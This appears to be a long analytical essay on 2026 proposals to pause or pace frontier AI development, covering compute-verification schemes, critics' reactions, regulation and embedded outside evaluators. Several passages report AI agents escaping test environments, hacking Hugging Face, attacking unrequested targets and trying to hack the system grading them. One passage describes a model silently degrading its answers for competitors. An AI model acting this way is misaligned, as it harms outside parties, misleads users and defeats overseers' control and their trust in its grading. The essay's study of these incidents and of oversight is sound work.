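In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein calls China perhaps the greatest barrier to AI arms control and notes that Anthropic's essay never mentions China. Favaro and Clark say a pause needs labs in "multiple countries", but they don't explain how to persuade a government to join if it may see a pause as a way to keep it behind. Goldstein also argues that a pause would be unenforceable without control over the chip supply chain.

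### What inspectors could check

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal for such control in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably be catastrophic. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent it, possibly for decades. This goes far beyond a temporary pause, but a temporary pause would need many of the same checks.

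Scher and colleagues would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring, and below 10²² it could train freely. The upper limit is strict, since they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many operations to train.

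| What inspectors check | How they would do it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Production and sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, surprise inspections | Chips sold before tracking began may be missing from the records |
| Data-centre power | Look for sites that use unexplained amounts of electricity | Training and serving customers both use power, and small sites don't stand out |
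| What the chips are doing | Inspectors on site, and later tamper-resistant devices on the chips | The devices are at an early stage, and inspectors must first find the chips |
| Approved training runs | Check that developers use only methods on an approved list | Undeclared runs escape the check |
| Research on better methods | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | A new idea needs no large building or rare equipment |

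Counting chips is the most promising check. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them, so inspectors have few factories to watch. Older chips are harder to count. Scher and colleagues insist on finding them because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if those are a small share of the world's total. They also don't trust voluntary declarations, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some chips.

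Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 unmonitored chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10²². They would draw around 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home electric car charger, so power monitoring would not find them. It could help find a hidden site with thousands of chips.

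Records of computation could eventually replace some of the inspectors. With remote attestation, a chip produces a signed report of the software it is running, which an outsider can check from a distance. But an owner could avoid installing the necessary update, and inspectors couldn't visit a chip if they didn't know where it was. Scher and colleagues therefore start with continuous physical access, though they acknowledge that it is costly and might expose company secrets.

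#### When better methods replace more chips

A limit on computing power becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take:

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
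| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

After a little over four years, a developer could reach the forbidden capability without needing approval. One big discovery could shorten that time. The Transformer design, for example, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress. Inspectors could keep lowering the limits, but Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers, which they don't want anyone to monitor, would eventually become dangerous.

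Scher and colleagues propose restricting AI research itself. They dislike doing so, but argue that if an agreement limits only chips, capabilities will keep improving through algorithms. They think the restriction is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could interview these people and protect those who report violations.

#### When existing models do the research

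Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI research. Once such a model exists, controls on training are not enough, because its developer can use it to develop better algorithms. Inspectors would also have to control how developers use finished models, which would be more invasive. By June 2026 Anthropic had the problem that this plan was meant to prevent.

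Anthropic's April experiment shows how little inspectors might see. The agents trained small models in runs of less than two hours. Even with 100 H100s, a run would have used less than a tenth of the compute at which monitoring begins. The agents were working on alignment, but experiments on making models more capable can be just as small. The chips running the agents would look to an inspector like chips serving customers.

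Interviews and whistleblowers would be less useful too. A secret project that once needed hundreds of researchers might need only a handful of people and many agents, leaving fewer people who might talk. If small companies come to do the work of much larger ones, as Favaro and Clark expect, checking on people will reveal much less about what a company is doing.

A slowdown aimed at recursive self-improvement would have to cover what models do inside the companies. Outside evaluators with lasting access to a developer could look at its research plans, its logs and how much computing power it gives to agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls placing such evaluators in each company the "key step" for verifying commitments. The plan puts coordination with authoritarian governments last, partly because their compliance would be hard to verify. Evaluators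 inside American companies could show that those companies had slowed but could not rule out a secret state project elsewhere.

All these checks are meant to detect secret violations. If a country openly left the agreement, its rivals would have only as much time to respond as it needed to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the world's chips, rather than leaving them in place, would give rivals more time. They would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, let countries disrupt the project by other means. They think their agreement would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but they saw no political will for it and expected delay to make it less effective.

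Much of the verification equipment did not yet exist in 2026. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government and industry build test sites for verification hardware and a fully verifiable data centre. It also calls for government agencies to set up research programmes, philanthropists to fund prizes, and intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring other countries' computing without their cooperation. Such monitoring would help most at the start, when governments trust one another least.

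### The case against pausing alone

Favaro and Clark accept that a single lab could pause immediately without any of this. But they argue that a lone pause would accomplish much less, because it would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation they think is missing.

The time gained might well be short. Scher and colleagues, who want a much stricter halt than Anthropic does, estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If a single American company paused with American competitors close behind, they would presumably catch up sooner. Anthropic made a similar argument in February to explain why it dropped its own promise to pause.

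This argument assumes that the other companies' speed is fixed, but leaders also affect how fast their rivals go. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If that is right, a leader that slows down puts less pressure on everyone else, and could gain more time than the length of its lead. Nobody knows how much more. Rivals might slow down too, or they might see a chance to win and speed up.

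AI companies sometimes pause training after a competitor does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies temporarily halted reinforcement learning, a part of training that rewards successful behaviour, after agents in test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet. OpenAI stopped first, without a treaty or a way to verify that Anthropic would do the same. However, the halts covered only some training, and Anthropic was also responding to similar incidents of its own. They are weak evidence that companies would follow one another in a general pause, when a company could gain the lead by continuing.

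A pause might also start the deliberation that Favaro and Clark want. Governments can dismiss an essay as marketing, as some critics did with this one, but a company that gave up revenue by pausing would be harder to ignore. Favaro and Clark don't consider this argument, though Williams and Freund made much the same point about the Responsible Scaling Policy. They could reply that the company would permanently lose its lead in exchange for temporary attention, which is plausible for a long pause but less so for one of a month or two.

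Anthropic also had options between pausing alone and waiting for a global system. It could have promised to slow down for a fixed period if named competitors agreed to do the same and let outsiders check. Anthropic would have lost little if they refused, and it would have asked them in public. It could also have limited its own use of models in research while continuing other work. It later took a smaller step alone, delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

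The essay's argument is therefore strongest against a long, complete pause by one company and much weaker against short or partial ones. Anthropic's leaders also differed in how they talked about pausing. In November, Amodei wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and supported slowing it instead. Favaro and Clark had wanted the world to have the option of either slowing or pausing. Amodei's view doesn't contradict the expectation they set out in June, because slowing down would meet it, but it makes an actual pause look less likely.

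Amodei did give one condition for stopping that doesn't depend on competitors. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition would be very hard to meet, because a company could have serious doubts about its next model and still believe that safe AI was possible in principle.

### The promised conversations

The conversations were the easiest part of the proposal to carry out, because Anthropic didn't need its competitors to slow down first. They were supposed to address some of the questions the essay had left open, especially about full recursive self-improvement and better ways to coordinate. By early December 2026, Anthropic did not appear to have published anything it presented as a result of these conversations, though it may have held some of them privately.

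Anthropic has described a different series of conversations with outsiders about the moral formation of its models. It planned to bring in legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions, and later to discuss how AI is changing work, institutions and the distribution of power. These subjects overlap with the essay's concerns, but Anthropic did not present the series as the one Favaro and Clark had promised, and the announced topics did not include how to verify a slowdown.

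On 28 July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Clark, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI.

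The letter showed that staff at rival companies could agree on the problem, which is some progress towards coordination. But its signatories also left open what should trigger a slowdown and how anyone would check it. Amodei's September plan was more concrete, but it was a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive. Favaro and Clark had written that "people outside AI companies should be involved in this deliberation", and a published account of the conversations would have shown readers what those people thought.

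## Reactions from June to August 2026

Many people heard about the essay through reports that Anthropic wanted AI development to pause. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the company was urging an industry-wide pause, which the headline called global. SiliconANGLE (2026) said the company's solution was a worldwide agreement to pause or slow down. Fortune's *Anthropic* (2026), a shorter item published the same day as Nolan's, was more careful and said the company was asking its peers to consider slowing down.

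Favaro and Clark asked for the option to slow down or pause AI development, which the world doesn't yet have. Clark told the BBC that the AI industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the essay. Headlines about a call for a pause had some basis, since Favaro and Clark also wrote that an effective slowdown would probably be a good thing. But many critics attacked a demand to stop immediately, which Favaro and Clark never made.

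Some readers also attributed a date to the essay that it doesn't give. Goldstein and the Fudan researchers both wrote that Anthropic was warning of recursive self-improvement in about two years. They may have been thinking of Clark's separate forecast from May, which runs to the end of 2028.

### Whether the internal data make the warning credible

People who took the warning seriously mostly pointed to Anthropic's own figures. Only a developer can see how much of its research is done by AI, and few developers publish anything so detailed. Goldstein thought Anthropic was "absolutely right" to issue the warning and found the company's rapid progress persuasive. Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, argued that readers could consider the company self-interested and still notice that the numbers were strange.

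Some supporters overstated the data. Goldstein wrote that Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster than eleven months before, but the test measured how much Claude could speed up code that trains a small, separate model. Goldstein also expected self-improving AI to shorten development from months to seconds, whereas Favaro and Clark expect the supply of computing power to determine its pace.

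Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* objects that nobody had independently audited the figures. It also points out that Anthropic did not distinguish gains made by AI doing research from those due to more chips, more data or human-led work. This omission is serious, since a company could write eight times as much code while its models improved mainly because it bought more computers. Anthropic's essay has good evidence that Claude speeds up the staff's work, but much less evidence of how much that speeds up the models' progress.

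The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay something of a "bait and switch". In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, he wrote that Anthropic was frightening people with a loss of control when it had shown only faster coding under human control. Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "recursive self-improvement". Marcus used the term for a coding tool that people can use to improve AI, and considered it already achieved. Favaro and Clark use it for full autonomy, which they agree nobody has achieved.

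Anthropic concedes in the essay that recursive self-improvement might take a new idea as important as the Transformer. The disagreement is over whether steady progress on coding and experiments makes the remaining steps likely. Marcus thought it didn't, but he also wrote that the essay's argument for slowing down "should be considered". Tom's Hardware quoted a harsher remark of his and left that one out.

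Other sceptics doubted the speed of recursive self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Arun Rao of UCLA, who expected it to take longer than Anthropic did. The article also quotes Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who pointed to shortages of data and computing power. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that today's language models don't understand the physical world well enough.

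Favaro and Clark discuss shortages of chips and electricity in the scenario where the trend stalls. How much these shortages would matter is unsettled. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks a chip shortage might not slow AI researchers until late in the process, if they can find better methods without running many large experiments. Epoch AI argues instead that research may need ideas and computing power to grow together. In that case, giving a laboratory ten times as many researchers but no more computers would mostly lengthen the wait to use the computers.

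Der Spiegel (2026) raised a related objection, that AI can't yet judge its own results well enough. If a system can't detect whether its latest change was an improvement, self-improvement may stop after one round. Favaro and Clark admit a similar weakness when they say people are still better at deciding which results to trust. The magazine also reported that Anthropic's developers had to check Claude's code line by line. Favaro and Clark write only that engineers direct and review the work, and that an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge.

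### Marketing before a share sale

Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing on 1 June, three days before it published the essay. A week before the filing, it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The Fudan researchers argue that the essay's figures could both alarm governments and impress investors, because a company that describes how quickly its AI is improving is also advertising its lead.

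Marcus made the charge most sharply. In remarks quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, he said Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take, and called this "cost-free" rhetoric. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the essay wasn't a genuine call to slow down. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found some marketing in the essay but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The analyst Larry Dignan called it fascinating, potentially scary and great marketing in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*.

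The timing is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks. The Anthropic Institute had promised these data on 7 May, more than three weeks before the filing, although a company preparing to sell shares would have had a rough timetable by then. Some of the essay's content is also poor advertising. Favaro and Clark call their most striking productivity figure an overstatement and say the company might stop developing its main product for a while. A commercial motive wouldn't make the figures false, but it is a good reason for someone else to check them.

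The complaint that Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer is harder to answer, because Anthropic had promised no action until its rivals acted. An article from TheStreet, republished by the Miami Herald (2026), proposed treating the warning as real if the language about slowing down reached the risk section of the company's public share-sale filing. That test is too easy to pass, because lawyers have every reason to list possible risks and listing one doesn't commit the company to anything. In the same article, Fan, the founder of the technology company Cysic, suggested watching for a real governance commitment. Investors would learn much more from that.

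### If Anthropic believes this, why doesn't it stop?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired the president's science council, complained that Anthropic warned of disaster and then raced ahead. "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you," he wrote. Five days after the essay, Anthropic released two more advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Ojha defends the essay's argument that pausing alone would mainly change who was in front, calling it "basic game theory". The Fudan researchers raise a case that is harder for Anthropic to answer, a 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to pause training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but Amodei did not. The letter called for a joint pause, so the argument against pausing alone doesn't explain why he didn't sign. He might have thought that 2023's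 models were not yet dangerous enough to justify a pause.

The programmer and AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison, suggested a less drastic step than a pause. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard thought the frontier would then, by definition, stay where it was. It wouldn't stay there for long, because a rival could use the model to build a better one, but the rule would remove the leader's advantage of having exclusive use of the best model for AI research. Howard didn't want a slowdown and preferred to open the technology up, but a company that did want one could adopt his proposal alone if it had the best model.

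Anthropic used its best model for its own research but limited how much Fable 5 would help outsiders with frontier AI development. Willison quotes the company's explanation that users would not see these limits. Anthropic could rewrite a request or alter the model's internal workings to make the answer less useful. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those affected would include the people most likely to compete with Anthropic or study the same problems. Willison disliked a model silently corrupting its answers to slow down research.

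### What Amodei asked governments to do

Anthropic made a more immediate proposal that month, for regulation rather than a pause. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that it was time for binding rules. Anthropic had previously supported laws, including California's SB 53, that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei thought earlier rules might have targeted the wrong dangers, but that models such as Mythos Preview had since made the risks clear.

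The model for the new rules was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Developers would have to submit any model above a certain amount of training computation to qualified outside testers, who could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised. They would test for four dangers:

- attacks on computer systems;
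- biological weapons;
- loss of control;
- automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner.

If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei wanted to confine this power to the four dangers and protect it from political favouritism. Developers would also have to maintain strong security for their model weights and report safety incidents promptly.

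| | The Institute's pause option | Amodei's regulation |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Frontier development, for a time | The release of a particular model |
| What triggers it | Left open | An unacceptable risk found in testing |
| Who decides | Left open | The government, drawing on outside tests |
| Who must take part | Leading developers in several countries | Developers of large models under US law, and ideally under similar laws elsewhere |
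| What has to exist first | A way to verify that others have stopped | Legislation and qualified testers |

Amodei's plan is much closer to something a legislature could pass, but it does less about the danger in the essay's third future. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside the company developing the models, and a developer blocked from releasing a model could still use it to build the next one. Amodei writes about deployment and release without saying whether the government could also restrict a model's use inside the company.

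Amodei accepts that tougher measures might be needed, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems become more like nuclear material than aircraft. But the essay advises against acting ahead of the evidence, while estimating that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology. Waiting for clearer evidence is risky if it takes years to pass a law but only months to develop a new model.

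A White House executive order issued two days before the Institute's essay relied on voluntary partnerships and did not require approval before release. On the same day, OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules, saying that elected governments, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI development.

### Would the rules favour Anthropic?

Sacks had long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or using fear to win rules that only large companies could easily follow. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research asked whether a pause was meant to freeze the market with Anthropic in a strong position. Favaro and Clark don't address whether a joint pause would preserve Anthropic's lead.

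Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that the argument returned in August. After the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote that the company had tried hard to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and helped smaller ones. Many of the rules it supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to the most advanced models. Sacks responded that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the office that licenses drivers in many American states and is notorious for its queues. He predicted that AI models would wait in similar queues for approval.

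The exemptions Amodei described answer the capture objection for a small start-up, but less well for a challenger about to reach the frontier, which would bear the full cost just as it began to compete. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a particular problem because nobody can reliably recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Amodei said the rules should leave room for such models while dealing with their specific risks. Kahn notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite the city's many regulations. But opening a restaurant doesn't cost billions of dollars, so the comparison shows only that safety rules and competition can coexist.

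Events in June made the simplest version of the regulatory capture argument less plausible. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, saw this as a major escalation in Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration.

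The order doesn't disprove Sacks's charge, since a company can seek favourable rules and still fall out with the government. But it did show that Anthropic could not count on controlling the power it wanted governments to have. It also provided a concrete example for Amodei's call for outside testing and safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The restriction, which turned out to be temporary, limited who could use the models but did not slow their development. The Fudan researchers joked that perhaps President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had read the pause proposal and decided to act in time.

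### Whether a slowdown would help China

Sacks also argued that American rules would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same ones. This objection is stronger against Amodei's proposed regulation, which one country could adopt alone, than against the June essay, which says a meaningful pause needs developers in several countries. But Favaro and Clark have no plan for what to do if China refuses to join a pause.

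Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would coordinate safety rules and try to attract more countries over time. Tighter control of chips might make a future pause easier to enforce. But a coalition meant to stay ahead of China also gives Chinese leaders reason to suspect that a pause is another way of holding them back.

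The Fudan analysis suggests what form that suspicion might take. It cites reports that Anthropic had placed six engineers at the US National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. It also notes that the company's two best-known limits on military use, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, leave many foreign military and intelligence uses open. The Shanghai researchers think this closeness to America's security services makes Anthropic a less convincing advocate for a global pause, whereas Sacks feared that the company's caution would weaken America.

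Kahn pointed out that China already had stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. That is some evidence that Beijing will regulate AI, but a country gives up much less by requiring labels than by slowing its best laboratories.

DeepLearning.AI supported regulating dangerous uses of AI but rejected a pause, because it wanted the underlying technology to improve as fast as possible and thought that talk of a pause encouraged unrealistic fears. A July commentary in Stuff favoured international cooperation to restrict some kinds of AI research, and noted that Pope Leo XIV had also called for slower development.

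### What other developers believed and did

In August, Booth (2026) reported in TIME's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research, and that the people building AI feared progress would soon "accelerate violently". The article includes the views of Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In a summary with the same title, CSET (2026) says the article raises the concern that researchers and policymakers might not keep up.

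Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, interviewed 25 AI researchers and found that those at the top companies worried about automating their own job more than any other. Twenty-five interviews can't establish how common this worry is, but they make it harder to treat it as Anthropic's invention. Before the essay, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* had reported that many staff at frontier companies expected AI to automate their jobs, some of them possibly by the end of 2026, but that their estimates of when this would happen varied wildly.

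Other developers were pursuing the same goal. OpenAI said it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its systems, and it was working towards a fully automated AI researcher. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. The Chinese company MiniMax marketed a model as "self-evolving" and said the model handled much of its own reinforcement-learning research. Japan's Sakana AI set up a laboratory for self-improving AI. These announcements use the term in different ways, and none describes a system that builds its successor without people.

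Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist and focus on the future of artificial general intelligence. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several top researchers to found a start-up, Discovery Loop.

Tom's Hardware had said in June that no leading laboratory would ever slow down. OpenAI soon did so in part, after its models escaped a research environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and that some of its largest runs were still on hold in mid-August. Meanwhile, it tightened the isolation of its test environments and monitored its models' reasoning more closely. OpenAI was responding to an accident and to the hacking abilities of an unreleased model,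 so its pause is little evidence of whether it would stop over a danger that had not yet arisen.

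## Embedded evaluators and the call to slow down, September and October 2026

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing AI development when they wrote in June. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown was necessary to give safety work time to catch up with what the models could do. He named two things that had convinced him.

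### What changed Amodei's mind

One reason Amodei gives for slowing down is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. He calls this recursive self-improvement and writes that it was starting to happen across the industry. He uses the term more loosely than Favaro and Clark do, and by their definition he is describing AI-assisted acceleration. They worried most about what would happen once people left the process, whereas Amodei wanted to slow down while people were still part of it.

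The other was July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded it. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

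That forecast is a personal judgement, and the incident can't show how quickly the danger will grow. But the incident exposes a weakness in the June essay's reassurance that misbehaviour is rare in ordinary work, because a low average rate is little guide to the harm that many agents could do if they all misbehaved together.

Amodei also explains why he saw little sense in the pause that an open letter called for in 2023. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers much more to work with, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable for alignment research but less convincing for laws, inspectors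 and verification equipment, which also take years to prepare and which people could have started on in 2023.

### The three steps

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Training would continue. The plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives an outside team lasting access close to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess the training process as well as the finished models.
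2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else and asked governments to require them at other companies. This went further than the June essay, which had promised research on verification but had not offered outsiders access to the company. On slowing down, Amodei's "must" was also stronger than Favaro and Clark's "option", but he did not promise in September that Anthropic would slow down by any particular amount. Anthropic's first limits on using AI to improve AI came at the end of November.

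Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination among democracies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rival companies to hold back their products. The June essay left how companies would coordinate to future conversations.

The biggest difference concerns China. Favaro and Clark thought a meaningful pause needed developers in several countries, while Amodei's plan lets the democracies start without the others. If Chinese developers keep their usual pace, the democracies can gain only as much time as their current lead, however sharply they slow down. Suppose that lead is six months, about the gap that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 between American companies and the nearest Chinese one. If the democracies halve their pace, they make six months of normal progress in the year before China catches up, so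 they gain six months. If they stop completely, China catches up after six months, and the gain is the same.

That is well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. If the rival also slowed, to three-quarters of its normal pace, the democracies could gain a full year by halving theirs. This gives Amodei a reason both to keep chips from China, as he had proposed in June, and to seek an agreement with it. But he wants pacing to preserve America's lead, which makes such an agreement hard for the Chinese government to accept.

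### A resignation in protest

A few days before Amodei's essay appeared, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

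More than one company can believe it is the most careful, and each that does has a reason to go faster, even if all of them are sincere. The June essay argues against pausing alone on similar grounds, since it assumes that the world would be worse off if a less careful company took the lead. Coxon's description of the race helps explain how a company full of worried people keeps building, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic could end the race by stopping.

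Two people still at Anthropic supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking personally, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Marks said that researchers could nudge models towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them. The 10% figure is a guess, however well informed. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan deserves more weight, because few people are better placed to know.

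Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei doesn't list the resignation among his reasons for wanting to slow down.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

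On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR the access Amodei had promised. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the unpublished material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

A Japanese news editor, 春夏冬 (2026), reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic encouraged its employees to speak to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. The team works under an enforceable contract and does not share what it learns with the rest of METR, including METR researchers who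 work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information from evaluators, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, so a leak could be damaging, and because the details seldom matter for judging risk. When they do matter, someone at Anthropic can approve an exception.

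The company sorts its evaluators into three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what a narrow study needs, as chosen by Anthropic | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | The evaluator, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information |
| 3 | About as much as an employee, including how training and safeguards work in practice | The same as at level 2 |

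METR was the only evaluator at level 3. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing an analysis of its risks, incidents or safeguards, but it can require METR to cut information in agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property. Anthropic has the final say on what falls into those categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified and how much access it really had.

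Readers therefore depend heavily on METR's description of what is missing. METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is an early example. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, which went beyond the agreed categories in the October announcement. METR could at least list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers knew roughly what they were missing.

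#### The other evaluators

SecureBio, which works on biological security, was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. For an earlier pilot, it had received the unedited February report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic had answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. The pilot was a thorough review of documents, but Anthropic chose which material to share and could have blocked publication. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk for known weapons, and a low but quite uncertain risk for new ones.

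The consulting firm Accenture and its AI unit Faculty will test models and check safeguards. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the company itself says pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic also says an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the people doing the work might still worry about losing the contract. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits about trials that the evaluators would pay for themselves.

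### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four outside organisations. Each has a particular question to answer, and its access depends on what that question needs:

- Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, looks at whether they could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
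- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce, an AI research organisation, examines how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, helps monitor and debug training.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. By contrast, Amodei had called for ongoing access to whatever the evaluators need to examine.

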